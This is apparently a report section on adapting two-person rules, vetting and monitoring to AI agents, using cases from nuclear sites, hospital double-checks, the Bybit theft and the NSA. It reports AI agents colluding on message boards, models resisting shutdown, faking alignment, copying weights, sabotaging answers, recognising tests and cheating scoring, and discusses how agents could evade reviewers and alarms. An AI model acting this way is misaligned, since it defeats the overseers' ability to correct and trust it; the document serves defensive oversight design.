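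It is unclear how far these numbers apply to a two-person check, because nobody had told the agents to check one another. The 1,200 were also only the agents, out of tens of thousands, that found the message board, so "more than 90%" is not the share of copies that would join any given crime. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain settings, and they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that explanation. If it is right, a developer might be able to train reviewing agents differently.

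The incident is stronger evidence about isolation. OpenAI replaced the shared internal service on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board, and restarted its experiments the next day. By the end of 8 July the agents had created two new boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. The agents could still use the service as a channel after the messages were erased, and different copies thought of doing so.

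### Whether AI models report or shield one another

A reviewing agent may know that its report will get another agent shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes experiments on whether AI models protect each other. The eight models it names include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All the models tested protected themselves and other models in some cases. They deliberately put errors in their answers, changed settings to disable a shutdown, pretended to be aligned, and copied a model's weights elsewhere.

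*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI. The researchers suggested that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). The models may also be imitating the way people in their training data protect each other.

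Every model did this at least sometimes, but that doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary work. The situations were also invented, and a model that spares another from deletion might still report it for stealing. When designing a check, the cause matters less than the possibility that a reviewer will keep quiet when it can foresee what a report would lead to. A company could reduce that risk by not telling the reviewer what happens after a report. It could also suspend a suspected agent's access instead of deleting the agent, and tell the reviewer so.

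The Hugging Face investigators found a milder problem when they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description. The copy that reviewed the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second reviewer, which replied that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either reviewer was lying, though they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis was deceptive. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it. A company that uses one agent to audit another could therefore get a lenient report even if the two had not agreed to collude.

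### What is missing between copies

The clerk in the payoff example hesitated because he did not know what his colleague would do. A copy of a model can predict another copy's response much better, since it can use its own likely response as a guide. If one copy would propose a harmful act, the other would probably agree to it. The chance of a report, which had to be below 12% for the clerk, might be close to zero.

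Choosing the checker at random does not prevent collusion if all twenty reviewers are copies of a misaligned agent, because any of them would collude without being approached beforehand.

Rewards are also uncertain. A £40,000 payment works because the checker wants money for herself. Two misaligned copies may want the same outcome, so neither needs a share or has a reason to report the other. A developer could reward reporting during training, but would then have to find out whether the agent had learned to report wrongdoing in general or only in the cases that training covered. Punishment is also weaker, because an agent near the end of its run may have nothing left to lose, whereas losing a job hurts a clerk for years.

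Companies have some powers over agents that they lack over people. They can record and read every message between two agents, which few employees would tolerate. They can erase an agent's memory after each task, so that no friendship or obligation builds up. They can also give every agent a simple way to alert a human, tell it that raising an alarm is part of its job, and make sure someone reads the alarms. The Hugging Face agents had no such instruction, so it would be worth testing how much difference one makes.

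Cutting off contact is probably the most useful of these measures, but it would not stop copies of the same AI from arriving at the same plan independently. On the message board, agents often seemed to understand terse messages at once. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because they were the same or similar AIs working on the same or similar tasks. Two copies that have never communicated might likewise both decide to approve any payment that contains a certain odd phrase.

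### A human and an AI together

If a human checks the agent's work, most of the deterrents that keep two people from colluding still apply, but only to the human. An employee who gets an improper offer from an AI agent can report it without betraying a friend, and she still has a job and a reputation to protect. The agent can't predict for certain what she will do, but it might still offer her money or help with a fraud of her own, or threaten to reveal something it has read in her email.

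The employee is at least as likely as the AI agent to initiate collusion. In the payoff example, the clerk had to give his colleague half of the £100,000, so he gained £20,000 on average after allowing for the risk of discovery. If an obedient AI agent fills her role, he keeps the full amount and his average gain rises to £70,000. He also doesn't have to find a dishonest partner. This is close to one person holding both jobs, so whoever instructs an agent should not also approve its actions.

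The clerk risks exposure because the agent colluding with him keeps logs. If those logs raise the chance of discovery from 20% to 70%, his expected loss rises to £105,000 and the theft is no longer profitable. This holds only if the clerk cannot edit the logs and someone else reads them.

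## Giving the checker the knowledge, information and time to refuse

A reviewer who would never take a bribe can still approve a theft she doesn't recognise. She may not understand the request, her screen may show it incorrectly, or it may be the hundredth she has opened that day. Each of these raises *q*, the chance that she approves a harmful act.

### Recognising a wrong act

On an American nuclear two-person team, each member must know enough to detect an error by the other. Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them, but a nurse can look at an error without recognising it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes practice emergencies in which 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double-check all reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and noticed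 nothing. In the other 15 they presumably didn't check that step.

Reviewing an AI agent's requests can be harder than a nurse's job, because the same agent may write code, move money and draft contracts within an hour. Suppose a manager understands 60% of an agent's requests and approves the rest on trust. Among the requests she understands, she misses one harmful act in ten. If harmful acts were spread evenly over all requests, *q* would be 46%, which might be about right for honest mistakes. But a misaligned agent can choose where to hide a harmful act, and if it picks a kind of request she can't judge, *q* is 100%.

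If the checker refused everything she didn't understand, she would block 40% of the agent's honest work. It makes more sense to send database commands to a database engineer and contracts to a lawyer. If nobody on the staff can judge an irreversible action, the agent shouldn't be able to take it.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. It forbids an organisation to act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras flagged a visitor as a banned fan, two trained stewards would each have to compare the pictures before anyone turned him away.

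This rule was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed it, along with other duties for such systems, to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Even then, the double check will not bind police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception because a false match could put someone in a cell, a more serious harm than the stadium visitor missing a game.

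The law requires two separate judgements but not separate evidence, so two stewards who compare the same blurred picture with the same photograph may well make the same mistake.

### Three signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025 thieves stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. News reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required signatures from at least three people, and the thieves got the required signatures from Bybit's own authorised signers.

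*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how this was possible. The signers reviewed and approved transactions through a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus group, broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and tampered with the page. The page worked normally for everyone else. Bybit's signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

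The signers could have discovered this from the data that their own wallet software or devices displayed when asking for a signature. But most people can't read those data, and Rivas and colleagues concluded that the signers approved them without checking carefully. An expert might have noticed an unusual type of operation, but this was weak evidence of an attack because Bybit had legitimately used the same type about five weeks earlier.

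The Bybit attackers deceived every signer by altering one web page, so they didn't need a dishonest signer or a stolen key. The three approvals were not independent, because they all relied on the same false description of the transaction. The Northern Bank gang, by contrast, had to take hostages in two homes to control two officials.

More signers would hardly have helped. Suppose that in 1% of attempted thefts the attacker falsifies the display that all the signers use, and they all approve. When the display is accurate, each signer independently misses 10% of thefts. One signer would let through 10.9% of attempts, three would let through 1.1%, and ten would let through 1.0%, and adding more could never bring the figure below 1%.

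A second display can lower that limit. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), an analysis by a security company, recommends that signers check each transaction with a separate program on a separate, secure computer, then compare its result, character by character, with the one on their signing device. Suppose that in the example the second display is also false in 1% of attempts, independently of the first, and that the signers stop whenever the two disagree. Three signers would then let through about 0.11% of attempts, a tenth as many as with one display.

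Rivas and colleagues also criticise Bybit's choice of wallet, which could carry out almost any operation, although Bybit mainly needed it for simple transfers. A wallet limited to transfers could have shown every request in words that a signer understands. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against preset rules, so that the check would not depend on what any signer saw.

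### When the agent writes the summary

A company repeats Bybit's mistake if it lets an AI agent describe its own actions to the person who approves them. Suppose an agent asks to "remove old test files" and attaches a command that also deletes the only backup of the payroll. A manager who reads only the summary will see nothing wrong, and if two more managers do the same, the log will contain three approvals of a command nobody has read.

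This can happen even if the agent isn't misaligned, because it may misunderstand what its command does. But a misaligned agent can write a false summary every time, so the 1% in the Bybit example would become 100%.

Tying the approval to the exact command, as Jing's experiment did, is necessary because it stops the agent from swapping the command afterwards, but it does not solve this problem. Bybit's signatures were also tied to an exact transaction, but the signers didn't know what they were signing, and their signatures were valid for the malicious transaction.

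The approver needs a description that the agent didn't write. For a payment, ordinary software can read the amount and account number from the order and take the supplier's usual account number from the company's files. For a deletion, it can list the files and mark those that have no other copy. A long program is harder to describe because its effects may not be obvious even to an expert. A company can apply the advice about Bybit's wallet by giving the agent a narrow set of tools, each of which produces requests that a human can read. An agent that pays suppliers needs a form with a payee and an amount. It doesn't need to run its own programs on the bank's system.

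The agent's explanation may give a reason that isn't clear from the raw facts, but it is safer for the approver to read it after she has looked at the facts and formed her own view.

### Two nurses and one medicine

Nurses distinguish independent from primed double-checks. In an independent check, the second nurse works out for herself what the patient should receive and compares it with what is in the syringe. In a primed check, the first nurse tells her what to expect, such as "this is five milligrams of morphine", which makes her more likely to see what she was told.

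At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and a flow chart set out what each nurse should do. Only 36 (1%) received one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed check, and the rest had an incomplete check or none.

The primed checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. Counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, the observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the researchers found 11% lower odds of an error with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. The hospital's nurses spent about 133 hours a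 day on these checks.

The nurses also double-checked 416 doses for which the policy did not require it. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 when a nurse worked alone. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for these checks, so they may have asked when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. But the lower error rate may also reflect simpler medicines, and nobody assigned the checks at random.

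*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three were of good quality. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no difference, and one measured only how often nurses double-checked as required. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

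Simulations give a clearer answer because researchers know which errors they have planted. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses caught more errors than nurses working alone, but still missed many. In a later trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, researchers made sure the double-checks were independent. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the planted errors, and pairs caught 77.7%.

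That improvement is real but much smaller than two independent checkers should provide. If each nurse missed 33.7% of errors and their misses were unrelated, a pair would miss only 11.4%, but the pairs missed 22.3%. By the formula for joint misses, a correlation of about 0.49 would produce that rate.

The pairs may have missed so many errors partly because nurses tried less hard when they had a partner, which psychologists call social loafing. The effect was strongest among nurses with less than five years' experience, who caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Having a partner gave this group no clear benefit. They caught 73% of errors alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. More experienced nurses caught 63% alone and 83% in pairs. These results give some experimental support to Sagan's worry that guards relax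 when others are watching, at least among less experienced nurses.

Some researchers now argue for dropping compulsory double-checks. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* cites an evaluation covering 4,417 children over 40 months, which found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay after compulsory double-checks were removed for high-risk medicines. Deaths from medication errors are rare, so this is weak evidence about the worst outcomes.

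All this evidence concerns honest mistakes, such as a nurse drawing up the wrong dose. A misaligned AI agent might try to hide a harmful act, so the figures probably overstate how well a human would catch one. They also suggest that a company should ask its reviewers to work out the right answer before they see the agent's, at least for the few actions important enough to justify the time.

### Alarms at Y-12

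In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into the Y-12 nuclear facility, where a single building held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons. Bunn and Sagan describe how the three passed through four layers of fences and set off several intrusion detectors. Nobody checked the alarms until the protesters had spent some time hammering on the building's wall and pouring blood on it.

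The guards had become used to false alarms. A new detection system produced ten times as many as the old one, and the cameras that would have let guards see the cause of an alarm from their post had been out of order for months. Heavily armed guards inside the building heard the hammering before dawn but assumed it was construction work that nobody had told them about.

The system detected the intruders, but the guards couldn't easily tell a real alarm from a false one. If an old system gave one real alarm for every hundred false ones, a guard who checked them all would find an intruder about once in a hundred trips. With ten times as many false alarms, the guard would find one about once in a thousand trips. Managers could have fixed the cameras so that guards could check each alarm at a glance instead of making a trip.

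Staff may also turn off a troublesome alarm. Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s where people leaving the vault area had to pass two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian. Work on medical isotopes in the building next door set off the American monitor every Thursday, so staff switched it off that day and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. An insider planning a theft would have known to do it on a Thursday.

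### Ten thousand requests a day

AI agents can produce requests far faster than people can judge them. Suppose a company's agents ask to take 10,000 actions a day and each request takes three minutes to review. A person who works for eight hours without a break can review 160, so the company needs 63 reviewers. If it reviews only 1% of the requests, one person can do it in five hours.

Three minutes is not much time for a check. The second nurse in the Sydney hospital spent an average of 6.4 minutes checking one medicine for one patient.

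Reviewers who check everything also almost never see a harmful act. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, each of the 63 reviewers will see one about every three months, with nearly 10,000 harmless ones in between. Clicking "approve" then easily becomes a habit. Suppose the reviewers miss half of all harmful acts as a result.

Suppose the company instead selects 100 actions a day for review based on their possible consequences, and this selection includes 80% of the harmful ones. The single reviewer then sees a harmful action about four days in five. If that keeps her alert enough to miss only 10% of the harmful actions she sees, she stops 72% of all harmful actions, compared with 50% for the 63 bored reviewers.

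This result depends on how requests are selected for review, and a misaligned agent would try to make its harmful action look like the 99% that nobody reviews. The reviewer has time for 60 more requests a day, but if she picked them at random from the other 9,900, any particular action would have only a 0.6% chance of review. Her spare time can't make up for a poor selection rule, so the company has to block or limit the most dangerous actions in software.

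Software teams already have trouble reviewing what AI systems write. A programmer who wants to change shared code usually submits a "pull request", which a colleague should examine before accepting it. Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. When they are reviewed, another automated agent often does much of the reviewing, and the humans involved often steer the agent that wrote the code instead of examining the code independently.

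The same paper cites Zhong and colleagues, who studied 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds take more work, whether the code was worse or the reviewers were more careful, either of which might be the reason. If three-minute reviews became 11.8% longer, the company with 10,000 requests a day would need 70 reviewers instead of 63.

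An agent can also control how busy its reviewer is. If it submits a harmful request among 300 trivial ones on a Friday afternoon, the reviewer may rush through them all. A company can prevent this by limiting how many requests each agent may submit and by making unreviewed requests wait. If unanswered requests go through automatically after an hour, the agent can get anything approved by keeping the reviewer busy.

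### Being free to refuse

A checker who recognises a harmful act still has to stop it, which can be unpleasant. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a medicine that a senior colleague has prepared. Their review of 14 studies found that nurses also skipped or weakened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms or the lack of a second nurse, and because they thought the risk was low. Managers, rather than individual nurses, can fix most of these problems.

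An office worker may have similar reasons to approve a doubtful payment. Suppose an AI agent asks to send £100,000 to a supplier, and the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the payment is fraudulent. Holding it for a phone call would cost the company £200 in delay, while approving it without the call would cost £5,000 on average, so the company would want her to phone first.

Her own incentives are different. If she holds a legitimate payment, an impatient manager will complain, which she would pay £500 to avoid. If she approves a fraudulent one, she can point out that the paperwork looked fine and that somebody else signed too, so the blame costs her the equivalent of only £2,000. On average, approving costs her £100 (5% of £2,000) and holding costs her £475 (95% of £500), so she approves the payment.

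The company could punish her more harshly for approving frauds, but she might then refuse far too much or try to hide her mistakes. It is usually better to reduce what it costs her to hold a payment needlessly. In this example, she will make the phone call if that cost is less than about £105. Her manager should therefore not be the person whose project is waiting, and her targets should not reward the number of requests she approves. She should also be able to pause an action without proving that it is harmful, since at first she often has only a vague suspicion.

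The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make some of this technically possible. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". Article 14 does not cover what should happen to an employee who presses the stop button and turns out to be wrong. Her employer has to decide that in advance, because she will consider it when deciding whether to press the button.

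The condition about a safe state matters for AI agents because stopping one mid-task can do damage. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new system and deletes each old record once it has copied it. Halfway through, it asks for permission to continue. If the reviewer refuses, the company has two incomplete sets of records, so she will be under pressure to let the agent finish. Refusing would have been much easier before the move began. The agent should therefore have to submit the whole plan before its first step, including a way to undo each step, and leave the old records intact until she has checked the new ones.

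A refusal also has to bind other reviewers. If an agent can take a rejected request to someone else, it only needs to find one reviewer who is tired or poorly informed. The system should send a repeated request back to the person who refused it, or at least show the next reviewer that person's decision and reasons.

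## Vetting and monitoring those who hold access

A checker who is free to refuse can still be unfit for the job, perhaps because she drinks or has taken a bribe. Organisations therefore vet people before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. Nuclear forces do this through personnel reliability programmes, and the US Air Force requires certification under such a programme before anyone can join a two-person team.

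### How a reliability programme works

Before a technician can work on nuclear warheads, investigators look into her past, including any crimes or debts, and medical staff review her health. An official then reads their findings, interviews her, and certifies her only if he is satisfied.

The evaluation continues for as long as she holds the job. Her supervisor and the medical staff watch for changes. She must report her own problems, such as a new medicine that makes her drowsy, and any worrying behaviour by colleagues. If a doubt arises, the official can take her off nuclear work at once and investigate afterwards. Temporary removal should not be a punishment, because people would then hide their problems. If the problem is lasting, she loses her certificate.

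Bunn and Sagan list the signs that such monitoring should detect. Some concern reliability, such as drug abuse, mental illness or a grievance against the employer, and can make even a loyal technician unsafe near a warhead. Others concern loyalty, such as corruption, new political allegiances or recruitment by an outside group.

The International Atomic Energy Agency calls measures of this kind preventive because they remove possible insiders before they act. Camp and Williams, in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, explain that the agency wants nuclear sites to add protective measures, which detect, delay and respond to a harmful act. A second person in the room is a protective measure because she can notice a theft and interrupt it.

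### Why vetted people still work in pairs

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of many years, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the Luch nuclear facility in Podolsk, Russia. The economy was collapsing along with the Soviet Union, and he wanted to buy a new stove and refrigerator. Camp and Williams describe in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation* how he took small amounts while his colleagues were out of the room. A background check could hardly have predicted the theft, but a rule against working alone would have removed those opportunities.

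An honest employee can also give in to threats, as the Northern Bank officials did. Bunn and Sagan point out that no amount of screening or monitoring will stop people from protecting their families.

Background checks also miss problems that are already there. Camp and Williams, of Sandia, studied ten spies and found failures in hiring practices, such as background investigations, in four cases. They chose the cases for their lessons, so 40% is not a general failure rate. One of the spies, Glenn Michael Souther, was poorly vetted. He was a US Navy photographer who began spying for the Soviet Union in 1980 and later worked at a top-secret Navy facility. He had a conviction for sexual battery and openly held anti-American views. His girlfriend compared the investigators' interview with her to a "five-minute job interview for a job at Kmart".

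The facility kept no record of who came and went, so Souther worked at odd hours when people were less likely to notice him. Camp and Williams think a two-person rule could have helped. Souther's ex-wife had reported his spying in 1982, but investigators discounted her report. When they finally questioned him in 1986, they had gathered no evidence beforehand, and the interview only warned him. He fled to the Soviet Union.

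Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his lie-detector tests. Even a much better test would mostly flag honest people, because spies are so rare. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and the test catches 80% of spies but also flags 5% of honest people. It will flag eight spies and about 500 honest employees. The agency then has about 508 people to investigate, and the two spies who passed can cite their results as evidence of loyalty.

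A search for disloyalty can also miss people who do harm for other reasons. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. According to Bunn and Sagan, the best evidence points to Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at an Army laboratory. They say his main motive was probably to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, his field. The letters suggested sympathy with al-Qaeda, but Ivins had none, so a check for links to terrorists would have found nothing. A misaligned AI agent might similarly do great harm while pursuing an aim close to the one its developers intended.

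In the introductory calculation, vetting lowers *p*, the chance of an attempt, and a good checker lowers *q*, the chance that she lets it through. If vetting excludes 80% of would-be thieves, *p* falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. A checker who misses one attempt in ten then reduces the risk of a successful theft to 1 in 5,000. The organisation gets this full benefit only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the vetters' mistakes.

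### Warning signs that nobody acts on

Continuing evaluation works only if someone acts on what colleagues notice. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, such as power or water supply. In 97% of cases, supervisors or colleagues had noticed concerning behaviour before the attack, and the organisation had ignored it. In 92% of cases, the attack followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute.

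The study looked only at saboteurs, so it doesn't show that employers could have stopped nearly all of these attacks. Many harmless people also behave oddly at work. If a company has 10,000 employees, one of them a future saboteur, and a tenth of the staff give a colleague cause for concern at some point, it has about 1,000 suspects and can't dismiss them all. It can, however, revoke an employee's passwords before telling him he has lost his job, which takes little effort and fits the pattern of attacks following setbacks.

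Some warning signs are much harder to excuse. In November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors. A counterterrorism task force had also intercepted his emails to a man the press identified as the al-Qaeda preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

Bunn and Sagan, drawing on research by Amy Zegart, give several reasons why nobody removed Hasan. The procedure was slow, and the Army wanted to keep psychiatrists. The Army kept detailed notes on an officer at each post but destroyed them when he moved, and the reports that did follow Hasan were all positive. His colleagues knew he would soon transfer and become someone else's problem. In military slang, a poor officer who gets good reviews so that another unit will take him is "packaged for export". Two offices of the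 task force each believed the other was watching his emails.

A company could repeat the mistake made with the Army's files. If each department keeps its own notes on an AI agent's odd behaviour and deletes them when it switches to a new version, nobody will see that the same thing happened in six departments. The company should keep all the notes in one place and retain them when versions change.

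### When the insider can watch the investigation

Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working at the FBI, and in 2001 a court convicted him on fifteen counts of espionage. He worked in counterintelligence, which involves catching spies, so he could search the FBI's database for his name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. When he felt close to being caught, he changed how he contacted the Russians. He also avoided transfers within the FBI that would have required a lie-detector test.

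Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences need especially strict monitoring. These people include guards, who have committed a large share of the insider thefts at guarded sites.

An AI agent with permission to search a company's files could do in a few seconds what Hanssen did. It could read the security team's messages, find out which of its actions had raised an alarm, and avoid repeating them. The company should keep those messages out of the agent's reach. It could also leave a decoy file about the agent where the agent can find it, and alert a human whenever the agent opens the file.

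### Snowden and the NSA

The US government had vetted Edward Snowden and given him a top-secret clearance. He was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), where he worked as a system administrator, helping to keep its computers running. Privacy SOS's *NSA can’t trust ‘brilliant’ people, will replace sysadmins with computer programs* cites an NBC report, based on accounts from intelligence officials, that he could create and change user profiles and then use them to enter the network as other people.

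An administrator who can log in as anyone can defeat a two-person rule that exists only in software. He can make a request under his own name and approve it under a colleague's, and the log will show two people, as it did for the printing firm's two agents.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) audits the steps the agency took after losing classified and sensitive documents. The auditors put the loss at about 1.5 million documents, taken between August 2012 and May 2013. The National Security Archive has published a redacted copy of the audit.

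Accounts differ on whether Snowden showed warning signs. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said that no red flags had gone up, according to Rappler. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) described him as a disgruntled employee whose managers had reprimanded him two weeks before he began illegally downloading documents. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics vehemently denied the committee's conclusions. If the reprimand happened when the committee says it did, it fits the pattern of sabotage after a setback, but it would still have been a weak clue among thousands of employees.

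In a television interview on 23 June 2013, quoted in Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013), Alexander announced "a two-man rule" for administrators. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reproduces a fuller account. An administrator could now access or move key information only with another administrator present, and only two-person teams could enter the locked server rooms. Alexander warned that the change would take time because there were some 15,000 sites to fix.

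In August he went further and said that the NSA would cut the number of its administrators by 90%. HuffPost reported that it had about 1,000. He thought machines were probably better at some of their work, such as transferring data and securing networks. Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, agreed that the best defence was to need fewer trusted people. He noted that two-person control can double staff costs. Cutting 1,000 administrators to 100 would make it much cheaper to have those who remained work in pairs.

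However, whoever controls the software that does the administrators' work still has the power that Snowden had, and can do more harm than any one of the administrators it replaced. If an organisation carried out Alexander's plan today with AI agents, the agents themselves would hold the administrators' access, and the organisation would have to decide who checks them.

The NSA drew up 40 measures after the leak and told Congress in June 2015 that it had finished 34. The auditors examined seven that dealt with powerful users, and judged two effective, two partly in place and three ineffective. The two-person rule for data centres and machine rooms was only partly in place. At three of the four sites they visited, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment. Even if two people must enter such a room together, either can reach an unlocked server while the other is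 looking away.

The NSA also could not show that it had reduced the number of privileged users, meaning people with more access than ordinary work requires. It did not know how many it had before the leak, and officials said they had counted them in a spreadsheet they no longer had. The agency then took privileged access away from some users and made them apply to get it back. It reported this as a reduction, but the number of privileged users rose steadily from then on. A separate list of people allowed to copy data onto removable media had become corrupted in the months before the reforms began.

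NSA officials replied that they had acted urgently and had greatly reduced the risk by adding layers of defence. The auditors accepted that no agency could eliminate the risk and that the NSA had faced a crisis. They still thought it should have had a plan and a way to measure progress.

In 2018 the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had not properly implemented the two-person rule in data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One (2019) reported the same shortcoming six years after Alexander's announcement. The NSA had money, expertise and a strong reason to act, so an ordinary company should not assume that its own rule works just because a manager has announced it. A company that uses AI agents can start with an accurate count of the accounts that have special access, which the NSA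 lacked. That count may change every hour if agents can create other agents.

### Personnel security for machines

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, review the measures organisations use on staff and look for an AI counterpart to each. Martin used to run the British government's authority on personnel security, and Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They say none of the usual checks on job applicants carries over directly, so the upper rows of this table pair measures with a similar purpose. The last column adds a weak point for each.

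| Measure for staff | Counterpart for AI | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Check qualifications and work history | Read the model card, the developer's description of the model and its test results | The developer has a product to sell |
| Check criminal and security records | Ask about its reputation; perhaps one day consult an official record of AI wrongdoing | A new model has no record |
| Look for debts and suspicious associates | Examine the data used to train and update it | There is far too much for anyone to read |
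| Give psychological tests | Give personality tests | Results are patchy, and instructions can change the behaviour |
| Check mental health | Check whether performance has deteriorated | The supplier may have changed part of the system unannounced |
| Hold a security interview | Test it before deployment | The model may recognise the test |
| Control access and what leaves the building | The same | Companies use AI because it can process huge amounts of data, so they give it wide access |
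| Set rules and train staff | Write instructions for the AI and train its users | Outsiders can slip in instructions of their own |
| Supervise, monitor and investigate | The same | An agent may act faster than anyone can follow |
| Discipline | Decommission it | It may not care, or may try to prevent it |

Martin and Mercer also list twelve organisation-wide measures, such as leadership, risk management and security culture, which are the same for both. The measures an organisation takes after granting access thus carry over much better than those it takes beforehand. One reason is that access controls work the same way whatever the insider's motives, whereas vetting tries to discover those motives.

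A company that retires an AI agent should cancel any accounts the agent created and any jobs it scheduled to run later, just as it takes back a departing employee's keys. Some researchers give AI systems no exit procedures because they think a system is unlikely to go on doing harm after its removal. This is too optimistic for an agent that can leave such accounts or jobs behind.

Martin and Mercer also doubt that an AI system would turn hostile because its owner was about to decommission it. In the later peer-preservation experiments, some models changed settings to disable a shutdown. Martin and Mercer argue that misleading output comes from statistical patterns and is not evidence of intent to deceive. They may be right about the cause, but a company whose agent has disabled its off switch has the same problem whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

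They warn that an agent might persuade a human administrator to widen its access by claiming that it can't do its work otherwise, much as employees accumulate permissions over the years. They also warn that companies may test an upgrade less thoroughly than the original system. A new version can behave quite differently under the same name, so it is safer to treat it as a new employee who has taken over a colleague's passwords.

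### Tests that a model can recognise

Testing a model before deployment is the closest equivalent to vetting, and in some ways easier. Martin and Mercer note that software can run many tests quickly and that a language model never loses patience. They think a thorough evaluation might take a day, whereas judging whether a person is trustworthy takes much longer.

Test results are harder to trust because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models often recognised evaluations in their written reasoning and were less likely to act covertly when they did. Good results may therefore show only how a model behaves when it recognises a test. But models that recognise a test don't always behave well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 knew that software would score their work,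 and they tried to cheat the scoring.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of tasks when it believes the work is real. If it never recognises a test, a thousand tests will almost certainly expose it. If it recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those, it will do harm in only 0.05% of tests, and a thousand tests will have a 61% chance of finding nothing. It would then do harm in about 100 of its first 10,000 real tasks.

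Running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests, with the same files, tools and typing errors. Martin and Mercer recommend keeping evaluations secret so that nobody can game them. Secrecy also keeps the tests out of later models' training data. Models probably know a good deal about insiders already, since their training data probably include every publicly known case.

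AI systems have no career, family or debts for an investigator to examine, so much of the evidence used to vet people is missing. But criminals also can't coerce an agent by taking its family hostage, and foreign spies can't recruit it by offering to pay its debts.

A developer can also examine a model in ways that would be impossible with an employee. It can give the model the same task a thousand times, changing only one detail, such as whether the model is told that monitoring is off. An employee would remember the earlier attempts, but the developer can start the model afresh each time. If the model copies files only when it believes that nobody is watching, the comparison may reveal this, but a model that recognises every version as a test will still pass.

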